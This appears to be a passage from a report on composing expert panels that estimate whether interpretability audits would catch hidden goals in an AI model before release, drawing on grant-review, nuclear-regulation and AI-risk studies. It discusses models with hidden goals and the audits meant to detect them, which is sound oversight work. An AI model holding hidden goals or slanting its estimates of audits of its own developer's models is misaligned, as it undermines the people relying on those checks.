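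The result depends heavily on the size of the bias. The average laboratory effect of wishful thinking came to about 0.04 when converted to a detection probability. With a bias that small, a panel of outsiders with independent errors would need 19 members to do better than a panel of insiders of the same size. The largest gap between opposing forensic experts came to about 0.17, and a bias of that size would reduce the number of outsiders needed to two. An organizer can't tell which figure is closer to the actual bias of interpretability researchers.

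Mixing the groups is a reasonable response to this uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.2 among the outsiders, five insiders and five outsiders have a typical error of 0.08, lower than ten insiders or ten outsiders. The organizer could also give some people's answers more weight. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) describes a wide range of conditions under which unequal weights beat a plain average, but starts from the problem that groups seldom fully recognize who the experts are. In the example, one insider and one outsider have a typical error of 0.122 with equal weights. Giving the insider two-thirds of the weight, which is ideal, reduces this only to 0.115, while mistakenly giving the outsider two-thirds raises it to 0.141.

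### Optimism without a financial interest

Insiders may share a bias even if none of them owns stock or needs a grant. *The Quality of Expertise* argues that people research a question because they believe the research will be fruitful. If people's beliefs about their own likely impact are right on average, those who do the research must be too optimistic about it.

Suppose five equally informed graduate students estimate a new method's eventual detection probability at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the true value is 0.5. Only the two most hopeful choose to work on the method. A few years later they are the specialists, and if their views haven't changed, their average estimate is 0.65. Nobody has been dishonest, and the specialists would have nothing to report on a disclosure form. The same selection presumably happens in reverse among skeptics, some of whom chose a competing research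 program because they expected little from interpretability.

Experience should reduce this bias, as it did for the Google DeepMind researchers who gave up their hopes for sparse autoencoders, but only if the method has been through tests it could realistically fail.

### Li's study of medical research grants

The most direct evidence on the trade-off comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research for the US government. Committees of scientists score the grant applications, and some members work in the same narrow area as the applicant. These members are best placed to judge the work, but they may also want money and attention for their own area. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) used almost 100,000 applications to measure both effects.

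*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, in an earlier draft (Li 2013), models strategic communication, meaning advice from someone whose interests differ from the listener's. A committee can fund an application of unknown quality or spend the money on an alternative of known value *U*. A reviewer sees evidence of the application's quality, and this evidence is more precise if the application is in the reviewer's own area. The reviewer then sends the committee a message that is free to send and that nobody can verify. The reviewer wants what the committee wants, except that the reviewer gains an extra *B* if the committee funds an application in the reviewer's own area.

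A neutral reviewer recommends an application whenever its expected quality is above *U*, and a biased reviewer does so whenever it is above *U* − *B*. If the alternative is worth 70 points out of 100 and *B* is 5, the biased reviewer recommends everything above 65. The committee knows this but can't tell an application worth 67 from one worth 90, because the reviewer says "fund it" in both cases.

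The committee should still follow the advice as long as the recommended applications are better on average than the alternative. If expected quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, applications above 65 average 82.5, so the advice is worth having. At a bias of 30, the reviewer recommends everything above 40, and the average falls to 70, no better than the alternative. With any larger bias, the committee should ignore the reviewer. An audit panel should likewise listen to a moderately biased expert, but it learns nothing from the praise of an expert with so much at stake that they would praise the audit whatever the evidence.

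The model also gives a way to separate expertise from bias in the data. If reviewers know more about their own area, their presence should help strong applications and hurt weak ones, whereas bias in the area's favor should help both.

To test this, Li needed a measure of quality that also covered rejected applications. Applicants for these large grants often submit research that is nearly complete, and they tend to publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li matched application titles to papers that the same applicant published soon afterward, too soon for the grant money to have made much difference, and counted those papers' citations.

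Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But better scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Li got around this by using the difference between permanent committee members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones, who come in as needed. Their scientific qualifications are similar, but the permanent members have more influence. Suppose two applicants come before the same meeting, and each has been cited by two members. Both members who cited the first applicant are permanent, while the second applicant was cited by one permanent member and one temporary member. The applicants should be about equally good, so a difference in their chances should come from the influence of the members who know their work.

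Li found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Having more such reviewers among the permanent members helped the strongest quarter of applications but made little difference to the weakest quarter. Better information alone should have hurt the weakest applications, so bias in their favor apparently canceled most of that effect.

The published article concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, which in economics means they are at least as large. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimates that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. This margin is narrow, so a similar institution with somewhat more bias or less useful expertise could easily get the opposite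 result.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Scientists in an area tend to cite one another, so a fashionable area may look better than it is, and the reviewers who favored it will look well informed. The 3% also leaves out the effect on people who never apply. Li worries that a clubby field discourages newcomers, and says in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) that researchers who expect bias against them may put less effort into their work.

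### Reviewers who are harder on their own field

An experiment at a US medical school found the opposite bias. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 researchers scored 150 short proposals for research on endocrine diseases. The organizers randomly assigned each evaluator 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each evaluator was to each proposal by comparing the standard keywords that librarians use to index medical papers.

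Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant evaluators did. If only the closest evaluators' scores had counted, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking of 150.

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give lower scores because they notice more flaws, which resembles MacKenzie's theory that the people who produce technical knowledge see its weaknesses best. They reject rivalry as an explanation because they would have expected it to cause an especially strong reaction to the very closest proposals, and instead scores fell steadily as evaluators got closer. Nearly all evaluators showed the same tendency, and it didn't differ significantly with their seniority, sex or years since graduation, or with how novel the proposal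 was. These last comparisons used only 689 of the scores, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

In the experiment, distant evaluators' scores were no more scattered than close ones', whereas the bias-and-spread example assumed that outsiders have twice the spread of insiders. If outsiders had no bias and the same spread as insiders, they would be more accurate at every panel size. But the low scatter could also mean that outsiders were all responding to the same superficial features of a proposal, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy.

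The example also assumed that outsiders have no bias. Nobody knew the proposals' true quality, so the specialists may have been too harsh, or the others may have been too generous because they missed real flaws. In the second case, an organizer who chose outsiders for their neutrality would get inflated estimates. This could easily happen with generalists who know audits mainly from published successes. If outsiders overestimated by 0.10, as insiders do in the example, insiders would be the better choice at every panel size.

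The two studies probably disagree partly because NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and discussed it in committee, while the medical school's evaluators saw only the ideas. Li also defined closeness by whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, which often means knowing and respecting that person's work. An interpretability panel would be more like the NIH reviewers, because its members would recognize almost any tool on the list and know who had made it. They might well judge the field harshly in general but still favor a friend's method.

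*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 published experiments on how scientists judge one another's work. The evaluations depend most on who the reviewers are and what they know, while many other interventions change people's behavior but have little effect on their judgments. If the same is true of audit panels, careful instructions won't do much to make up for a poor choice of panel. But these experiments have no measure of true scientific quality either, so they can show that the choice of reviewers matters, but not which reviewers are right.

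### Reputation and employer as guides to accuracy

An organizer who decides to rely on insiders still has to identify the good ones. The obvious method is to ask other people in the field. Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this method in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011). They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related subjects. Participants rated their own and one another's expertise from 0 to 10. They then answered five to ten factual questions in the four-number format used in the IDEA procedure, discussed the answers and answered again.

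The experts largely agreed about who was expert. People's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even in workshops where most participants had only just met and had heard a brief introduction. But their status was a poor guide to their accuracy. The correlations between higher status and greater accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, and none was statistically significant.

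Experts with higher status may still give somewhat better answers. After discussion, the correlation was positive in five of the six workshops. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 participants, and in a group of 20 a correlation would have to be about 0.44 or more to count as significant. But the link is too weak for an organizer to pick one famous researcher and rely on that person's estimate. The group's average after discussion did about as well as the most highly regarded member's first answer, or better.

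*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar evidence from 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their accuracy showed no clear relationship with their age, their title or whether they worked for a government, a university or another employer. There was some evidence that the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't. So it may be worth requiring some research experience, but probably not a professorship.

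Employers seem to affect how confident experts are. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016) combined surveys of experts on the future costs of five energy technologies, including solar and nuclear power, in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*. Academics and public-sector experts generally expressed less confidence than private-sector experts, and Americans less than Europeans, although the pattern varied by technology.

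More confident experts are not necessarily more accurate, and the study of wind-energy forecasts in the previous section found no relationship between accuracy and type of employer. But energy experts' ranges have often been too narrow, so the academics' wider ranges were probably an improvement. If interpretability researchers follow the same pattern, replacing company employees with academics might leave the panel's best guess unchanged but lower the bottom of its range, which can be enough to block a release.

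Nemet and colleagues also found that experts became less certain when asked to assume higher spending on research. A panel asked about audits in 2032, after years of investment, should perhaps give wider ranges than one asked about audits today.

None of these studies covers people who know almost nothing about the subject, and no one appears to have compared interpretability specialists with trained forecasters on questions about audits. The organizer therefore has little direct evidence of how much wider the generalists' spread would be, and the choice depends partly on that number.

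### Why the NIH result may not hold for audits

Li could compare the value of expertise with the harm from bias because later papers and citations showed the quality of the grant applications. Nobody may ever learn how many models with hidden goals an audit would have caught. Interpretability experts might have the same mixture of knowledge and bias as NIH reviewers, or a much worse one, and the organizers could not tell which from the experts' estimates.

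The lack of results also limits what the experts know. Biomedical researchers can see over many years which lines of work succeed. Burgman and colleagues note that the best evidence for expert judgment comes from fields such as weather forecasting, where experts get quick, clear feedback, and that experts may do poorly where feedback is weak. Interpretability researchers get good feedback on planted flaws but almost none on goals that arise by accident.

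Insiders' advantage over outsiders should therefore shrink as the question moves away from existing experiments. Suppose that, for a model unlike any yet tested, the insiders' spread grows from 0.10 to 0.18 while their bias stays at 0.10. A single insider's typical error is then 0.21, slightly worse than an outsider's 0.20, assuming the outsider's spread hasn't also grown. An organizer might prefer insiders for a question about next month's audit of a familiar kind of model, but outsiders for one about audits in 2032.

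NIH committees also compare applications with one another, whereas an audit panel has to estimate a probability. If every reviewer added ten points to every application, the ranking wouldn't change and the same projects would be funded. The budget also limits the damage, because a bias toward one area can only take money from another. If every member of an audit panel adds 0.10 to the detection probability, more models pass and nothing offsets the error. The doctors who were too optimistic about their own trials made this kind of error.

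The stakes also differ, since a scientist who favors a related grant application may gain some attention for a shared research area, while an employee of an AI developer may own millions of dollars in its shares. Li told Kellogg Insight that bias could outweigh expertise in financial regulation, where the best-informed people may come from the banks. An employee who judges an audit of their own AI company's model is arguably more like the banker than the scientist.

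Li also described how hard it is to tell reviewers that "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest". This is particularly hard at the NIH because a reviewer's score combines knowledge and preference in one number. A panel on audits can ask a specialist which tools failed on which models, and other members can check much of the answer against papers and code, even if they don't trust the specialist's probability estimate.

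## Composing the panel and assigning roles

An organizer can use specialists' knowledge without relying on their probability estimates. The inventor of a tool can explain it and argue for it, while people with less at stake judge how likely the audit is to succeed. Nuclear regulators have run expert panels this way for years. This only works if the people judging can follow the argument, so the organizer has to start by identifying what the panel needs to know.

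### The knowledge to look for

Evaluators are the panel members who weigh all the evidence and give the probabilities that count. For the sample question about model M, they need five kinds of knowledge among them:

- interpretability methods: what each tool on the list measures, and how it fails
- practical auditing: how much four people can get done in ten working days
- training test models with hidden flaws: how a planted flaw differs from a goal that arises by accident
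- other detection methods, such as behavioral tests: what the auditors would find without looking inside the model
- probability judgment: how to turn all of this into a number and an honest range

Few people will have more than two or three of these. Probability judgment is the easiest to forget, because people tend to assume that anyone who knows a subject can put numbers on it. In Murray and colleagues' December 2025 study of cyber risk, one of the nine experts gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline for attackers without AI, and had apparently ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one quantity whether the AI could solve only easy hacking tasks or very hard ones. All nine experts had equal weight, so each of these answers made up a ninth of the result.

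The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also had trouble with expertise being spread across different people. Its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes a case about leaks between a reactor's cooling systems. The questions covered valves, pipes and risk modeling. The six experts could skip any they felt unqualified to answer, but they answered nearly all of them. Afterward they rated their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5, but neither the project team nor its reviewers thought this solved the problem very well. The NRC now advises organizers to look for people who are comfortable with every area, or else to narrow the question.

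The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The researchers warn that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialize in. An audit panel would have the same problem if only interpretability researchers answered the question about interpretability.

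It seems better to have every evaluator study the same evidence and then answer the same narrow question. The NRC recommends sending out the evidence at least a month before the first workshop, after two weeks wasn't enough in a project on human error in nuclear plants.

### Building the pool and recording refusals

Organizers should write down their selection criteria before they think of names. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), which deals mainly with earthquakes at nuclear sites, suggests criteria that include published research, enough free time, and a willingness to defend a position without speaking for an employer. Candidates who know the criteria in advance can't easily object if the organizers later remove them for breaking one. Published research is a sensible requirement for specialists on an audit panel, but forecasters should instead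 have a record of scored predictions.

The next step is to list candidates separately for each kind of knowledge. Organizers can find auditors and people who train flawed models in papers on auditing games, and forecasters in the rankings that forecasting platforms publish. Organizers who keep a single list will probably fill it with well-known interpretability researchers, because those are the names that come to mind.

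Many organizers add to their lists by snowball nomination, asking each expert to suggest others. This works well for finding people who do audits but rarely publish, but it also carries over some of any tilt in the first list. Suppose half of a field is hopeful about audits and half is doubtful, but five of the first six people on the list are hopeful. If everyone names the same number of people, and 80% of each person's nominees share their view, the first round of nominees will be 70% hopeful and the second 62%, still above the field's 50%. To counter this, organizers could ask each person to name someone they respect but disagree with.

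A convenience sample consists of whoever is easiest to reach, usually people the organizers already know. For an organizer at a nonprofit concerned about AI, these will be other people with that concern, and for an organizer at a developer, they will be colleagues.

Refusals can bias a panel even when the invitation list was carefully built. Suppose organizers invite 40 specialists, of whom 20 would give a detection probability of 0.65 and 20 would give 0.3. The average is 0.475, so with the 10% prior from the earlier examples, the undetected risk is 5.3%. If eight of the specialists with the higher estimate accept but only four of those with the lower one do, the panel's average is 0.53 and the risk is 4.7%. The model then passes the 5% limit, which it would have failed if everyone had accepted, even though no one changed their mind or exaggerated.

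To limit the bias that refusals can introduce, organizers can invite people by group and replace anyone who refuses with someone from the same group. They should also record who refused, their group and their reason. If a developer's lawyers forbid its auditors from taking part, readers of the result ought to know. Organizers could also ask everyone who refuses for a quick estimate by email. These estimates would be too casual to count toward the result, but they would show whether those who refused were noticeably more doubtful than those who took part.

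Paying experts should reduce the number who refuse. According to the NRC, paying outside experts for their time has helped keep them engaged until the work is finished.

### Two panels on AI risk

Two recent studies of AI risk show how experts are recruited in practice. The larger is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers before revising their own.

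| | Cyber risk study (2025) | Delphi study (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 9 | 272 |
| Invitations the researchers could track | 43 | 826 |
| Share of those invited who took part | 21% | 20% |
| Entry criteria | An established record in cybersecurity, or participation in similar studies | At least two years in a relevant job, or three substantial research contributions |
| Recruitment | Direct approaches | A database, nominations by participants, a public self-nomination form and professional networks |
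| Discussion | An online workshop run by superforecasters | Anonymous written comments |

About four in five of the people invited to each study did not take part. The larger panel therefore gives a more precise picture of people who accept such invitations, but it may not represent the field any better. Of its 272 members, 163 came from the tracked invitations, and the other 109 presumably volunteered or heard about the study through their networks. The researchers think people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. They also report that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

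The small study could require weeks of work from each person, which few of the 272 would have agreed to. An audit panel needs the same kind of effort from its members, so it will have to be small, and the choice of each member will matter.

Neither study's entry criteria would be good enough for an audit panel. Someone can work in AI governance for two years without ever using an interpretability tool, and neither study required a record of accurate forecasts. The Delphi researchers chose AI specialists because they doubted that general forecasters could tell 24 technical risks apart. They accept that the specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated. In the cyber study, superforecasters ran the discussion but gave no estimates. If an audit panel gave a few seats to people like them, its estimates would draw directly on their skill with probabilities.

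### Evaluators, proponents and resource experts

In the 1980s, two large studies based on expert judgment reached significantly different results about earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Experts within each study also disagreed. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which designed a stricter procedure. Engineers have since used it in several countries.

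In the NRC's 2018 version, a proponent expert argues for a particular model, explains its assumptions and limits, and defends it against criticism. The proponent has no say in how much weight the model receives. A resource expert presents data impartially, including how researchers collected them and what flaws they have. The evaluators question both experts, decide what to believe, and write down their reasons. A separate review panel, usually of four to seven people, follows the whole project. Its members check whether the evaluators have justified their conclusions, without having to agree with those conclusions.

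The NRC's 2024 guidance covers other kinds of nuclear risk and uses some of the same titles for different jobs, which can easily confuse anyone who reads both documents.

| Job | 2018 earthquake guidance | 2024 general guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a position | Proponent experts | Proponent experts |
| Giving the judgments that count | Evaluators | Proponent experts |
| Combining them into one distribution | Evaluators | Technical integrators |
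| Supplying facts impartially | Resource experts | Resource experts |
| Checking the process and the reasoning | Review panel | Peer reviewers |

The 2018 arrangement suits an audit panel better because the people with the strongest commitments can inform the panel, but their own probabilities don't count toward its estimate. For example, the inventor of a probe for deception would act as a proponent. The researcher who ran an auditing game could be a resource expert and report how many teams failed, how long they took and which tools they used. An employee of model M's developer could explain what access the auditors will have.

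In both documents, the result should represent the "center, body, and range" of expert thinking. The center is the best estimate, the range is the span between the lower and upper limits, and the body is the shape of the distribution within it. For a detection probability, the center might be 0.5 and the range 0.15 to 0.85, with most of the weight between 0.35 and 0.65.

But the NRC asked for the views of the technical community in its 2024 document and for technically defensible interpretations in its 2018 one. The 2018 wording lets evaluators reject a popular view, or build a model nobody has published, as long as they can justify it. The difference matters in a field that attracts optimists. In the earlier example of five graduate students, a faithful summary of the specialists' views would be centered on 0.65, although the true value was 0.5. An audit panel should therefore aim for defensible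 interpretations.

The NRC also warns against including an indefensible view with a small weight just to look open-minded. On an audit panel, evaluators who think a detection probability of 0.99 is absurd should leave it out and explain why. The opposite mistake, settling on too narrow a range, is probably more common. Experts may make it if they consider only published models, and almost all published work on audits is about planted flaws.

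No numerical test can prove that a panel has captured the center, body and range. The NRC points out that anyone with such a test wouldn't need the panel. The case for the procedure therefore rests on practitioners' experience and on regulators' greater confidence in the results, not on a record of accurate estimates. The procedure is a sensible model for audit panels, but nobody has shown that it would make their estimates more accurate.

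The developer of model M would be the sponsor, which pays for the study and may watch the workshops but must not interfere. Nuclear sponsors sometimes choose a plant design with a certified limit on ground shaking before the experts have finished. Evaluators who saw their provisional results might shift their estimates toward a level of shaking that the design can withstand. The NRC recommends showing them early results only in relative form, such as a ratio to a baseline. Organizers of an audit panel could likewise tell evaluators which assumptions matter most without revealing whether their current average puts the undetected risk above or below 5%.

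### Can the inventor of a tool also be an evaluator?

The 2018 rules let an evaluator speak as a proponent and then go back to being impartial, provided everyone in the room knows about the switch. The NRC reports that this has worked well. Some people revealed specific weaknesses in their own models, and a few suggested that the panel not use those models. In its 2024 guidance, the NRC also permits switching but cautions that a complete change of role is psychologically and socially difficult.

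The caution seems right for audits. In the forensic experiment described earlier, 15 minutes with a lawyer was enough to shift many experts' scores toward the side they thought had hired them. An inventor who has just spent an hour defending a tool in front of colleagues will probably find it harder to be impartial than those experts did. A panel can learn about a tool's weaknesses from its inventor without asking the inventor for an estimate. Switching between proponent and resource expert is less of a concern, since neither role produces an estimate.

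A more serious objection is that in a small field the evaluators have commitments too. An interpretability researcher who invented none of the tools on the list may have trained someone who invented one, or may be working on a rival tool. Calling such people "evaluators" doesn't make them neutral, and it may lead readers to trust their estimates more than they should.

The nuclear rules deal with this by requiring evaluators to be willing to criticize models they developed themselves, and by requiring the team's leader to remove anyone who keeps taking sides. The NRC is less clear on whether people can do what it asks. In 2018 it wrote that the most effective remedy for experts' biases is to make them aware of the biases and encourage them to resist. By 2024 it had concluded that very few kinds of training work and that nobody can eliminate such biases. The 2018 document also treats motivational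 bias as a deliberate attempt to affect the outcome, so it offers little help with the sincere kind, which is likely to be the bigger problem among researchers who believe in their work.

Assigning roles keeps the most committed people's estimates out of the average and makes the remaining evaluators defend their estimates against critics. Those evaluators still won't be neutral, but organizers can choose people with different commitments so that their errors are less likely to all be in the same direction.

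### An illustrative panel of twelve

The following panel has twelve evaluators in four groups of three. It is one reasonable design among many.

| Group | Members | What they add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | Three who have used the listed tools but invented none of them, including one published critic | How the tools fail | Shared hopes for the field |
| Auditors and builders of test models | Two who have carried out audits and one who has trained models with hidden flaws | What is feasible in ten days, and how artificial the planted flaws are | Experience mostly of planted flaws |
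| Specialists in other detection methods | Three who work on behavioral tests, monitoring or control | What an audit would catch without interpretability | Competing research programs |
| Generalists | Two forecasters with scored records and one risk analyst | Skill with probabilities and ranges | Dependence on what the others tell them |

Choosing groups of equal size means choosing to give them equal weight. If the three interpretability researchers overestimate by 0.10 and everyone else is right on average, the panel's average is too high by 0.025, which understates the undetected risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If the auditors share the bias, the error doubles. If everyone on the panel shared it, the risk would be understated by one percentage point. An organizer who thinks specialists deserve more weight can give them more seats, but should say so and explain why.

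If each group has three people, the panel can lose one to illness or a new job and still have that group's knowledge. The organizers can also compare the groups, but only roughly. If individual estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of about 0.16. A gap of 0.1 between interpretability researchers and generalists would mean little, while a gap of 0.4 would be hard to attribute to chance.

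No two evaluators should have the same employer. The NRC asks only that no single organization dominate, but a stricter rule is feasible with twelve seats and probably wise, because a few companies employ so many of the specialists.

Twelve people are too many for one discussion. The NRC tested its general guidance on three projects, each with four to six experts giving judgments. It found that workshops become less effective with more than six or seven people, because they lose track of one another's arguments and fall back on shortcuts. The twelve evaluators can hear the same presentations and then split into three discussion groups of four, with one member from each row of the table. Comparing the groups' estimates would also show how much they depend on who talks to whom. In the 2025 pilot described in the first section, two discussion groups ended far apart after seeing identical materials.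 If these three did the same, the organizers would know that the average could easily have come out differently.

Two proponents complete the design. One, ideally the inventor of the most important tool on the list, argues that the audit would work, and the other, a skeptic, argues that it would not. They get equal time, and each must describe the weak points of their own case and answer questions. Both leave before the evaluators write their second, private estimates under the IDEA procedure.

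The main reason to have exactly one proponent on each side is that evaluators hear the best version of each case from someone who believes it. But two equal speeches can make a lopsided question look balanced, so the organizers should remind evaluators that they may find one side unconvincing. A two-sided debate can also hide positions in between, such as trusting simple probes but not sparse autoencoders. If neither proponent holds such a view, a resource expert should present it.

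Including resource experts and reviewers, the project would need perhaps ten specialists in interpretability or auditing. They may be hard to find in a field where a major review had 29 authors. The NRC cautions that elicitation may be the wrong method when there are too few experts to represent the technical community. An organizer who can't fill a group should publish the result with the empty seats marked rather than fill them with friends of existing panelists.

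### Opponents who look for a test together

Proponents on a panel try to persuade the evaluators. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests adversarial collaboration for the disagreements that remained after its three rounds.

In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together 22 people who were either worried about AI risk or skeptical of it. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at about 0.1%. They discussed their disagreement at length and looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would bring their estimates closer together.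 Neither group moved much toward the other. The participants expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap.

That is discouraging, but a disagreement about audits may be easier to narrow, because researchers can run an auditing game in weeks. Suppose a proponent puts the detection probability at 0.7 and a skeptic puts it at 0.3. They design a game both consider fair, with a flaw that nobody planted directly and auditors who receive no examples of the bad behavior. If the auditors succeed, the proponent would move to 0.75 and the skeptic to 0.5. If they fail, the proponent would move to 0.5 and the skeptic to 0.25. Either result would narrow the gap from 0.4 to 0.25.

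The organizers can also use these answers to calculate how likely each person thinks the auditors are to succeed. Someone's current estimate should equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. For the proponent, 0.75 × *s* + 0.5 × (1 − *s*) = 0.7, so the chance of success, *s*, must be 80%. The same calculation for the skeptic gives 20%. If the skeptic says that the auditors will probably succeed, those answers are inconsistent, and the organizers can ask which one is wrong.

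Even if nobody runs the game, the two opponents will have agreed on what a fair test looks like, and their description of it would help the evaluators more than another speech from each. However, they may agree on a test that is easy to run but has little to do with the model the question is about.

### Language models as panelists

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with language models. Each model played five people with different backgrounds, who gave estimates and reasons. In the full procedure, another model summarizes the answers without naming anyone, and the five simulated people revise their estimates.

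To measure accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three sets of hacking tasks for which researchers had published the success rates of various AI agents. They hid one success rate at a time and had the models estimate it from the others. For the two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the visible results.

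There are three reasons to doubt that the models would do as well on audits. First, their ranges, which may have been too narrow, contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. Second, much of their accuracy came from recognizing the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on one set of tasks and −0.40 on another. A model trained on a lot of text about AI systems can roughly rank them by capability, but nobody has published a comparable ranking of audits. Third, on one set of tasks the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent shown to the models. Estimating how well an audit would work on a more advanced model requires the same kind of extrapolation.

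Simulated experts agree fairly well with human experts on probabilities. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts and compared its answers with those of their nine human experts. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70% lower. It also sometimes estimated that an AI able to do harder tasks would help criminals less, even though the prompt stated that such an AI could do all the easier tasks too.

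The five invented experts disagreed with one another less than the human ones did, possibly because they were all the same model. If each has a typical error of 0.20 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the five reduces the error only to 0.18. With five people whose errors were independent, it would fall to 0.09. Even fifty invented experts would be hardly more accurate than one.

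Panelists also have to judge whether safety research is convincing, and language models seem to be poor at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

The makers of these models have a stake as well. A panel that used Claude to estimate how well an audit of Claude would work would be relying on a product of the company that wants to release the model. Claude's estimates could be biased even if Anthropic didn't intend it, because Anthropic chooses what its models learn from and which answers to reward, and the public writing on interpretability includes a lot of Anthropic's own. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, although rivals' models could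 be biased the other way. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, two models that anyone can download, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the leading ones, but their developers also have products to sell.

Organizers can at least test a language model for this bias more easily than a person, who would notice being asked the same question twice. They can ask it the question in two separate sessions, so that it has no memory of the first when it answers the second, and change only the name of the developer whose model the auditors examine. If the estimate rises when the name is Anthropic, something other than the evidence is affecting it.

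For now, language models are more useful for testing questions before the panel meets than for serving as panelists. When Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a ransomware study done with human experts, the models' estimates for one task consistently differed from the experts'. The written reasons showed that the question's assumptions were ambiguous, and clearer wording produced consistent estimates. Organizers could test the question about model M on a few dozen simulated panelists in an afternoon and fix any ambiguous wording before twelve people spend weeks on it.

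## Declaring interests and limiting what conflicted experts may do

Before organizers choose evaluators, they have to decide which interests an expert may have and still give an estimate that counts. Almost all interpretability specialists have some interests, so requiring complete neutrality would leave most evaluator positions unfilled. Agencies that assess cancer risks, medicines and nuclear plants have the same problem. Most require experts to declare their interests, then limit what those with the most serious interests may do.

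### Financial, institutional and intellectual interests

*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* uses a 2022 classification by Akl and colleagues that separates a person's interests from those of the institution that employs them. An individual can have a direct financial interest, an interest in professional status, an intellectual interest or a personal one. An institution can gain money directly, sell more of its services or benefit in some nonfinancial way.

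On an audit panel, shares in the developer of model M would be a direct financial interest, and a published forecast that audits will work would be an intellectual one. Institutional interests are easier to miss. A professor with no shares may run a laboratory that depends on a developer for grants or for permission to study unreleased models. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004) lists what the World Health Organization (WHO) considers when a company funds an expert's institution, such as how much the company pays and whether the money supports the expert's own research. By that standard, $50,000 would matter if it went to the expert's own small group, but hardly at all if it went to another department of a large university.

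Intellectual interests are the hardest to separate from expertise, because someone who has spent ten years on a method knows a lot about it and wants it to work. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* cites a Tufts University report on researchers who have staked their careers on a theory. Such researchers are likely to resist the conclusion that their field never had anything to find.

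### Why the National Academies balance opinions

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, treat money and opinions differently. Under their *Policy on Composition and Balance, COI, and Independence*, a person has a conflict if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect their finances, or those of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child. In an earlier statement, the Academies explained that a conflict of interest means more than individual bias. They expect committee members to have points of view, which the Academies try to balance.

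Under this policy, a shareholder in M's developer would probably have a conflict if the panel's estimate could delay M's release, but a researcher who owned no shares and had written ten papers arguing that audits can find hidden goals would not. The organizers would balance the researcher's view by making sure that the panel also included someone who doubted that audits can do this.

One reason for this distinction is that people usually acquire strong opinions through the work that makes them useful to a panel. Another is that other members can challenge an opinion with evidence, but discussion doesn't change how much a shareholder gains from a release. An organizer can also pair an optimist with a skeptic, but will rarely find one shareholder who would lose as much from the release as another would gain. The IAP, a network of science academies, notes that a panel may need one strongly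 held view to balance another.

Even so, an expert can hold an opinion too strongly to serve on a panel. TERA, which organizes scientific reviews, applies the Academies' 2003 rules. According to its *Panel Selection & Conflict of Interest*, it accepts most biases but rejects people who could not consider evidence against their position. The NRC quotes older advice that lists viewpoints "unalterable by conflicting data or reason" among potential conflicts of interest. Organizers could test for such views by asking each candidate what result would change their estimate by 0.2.

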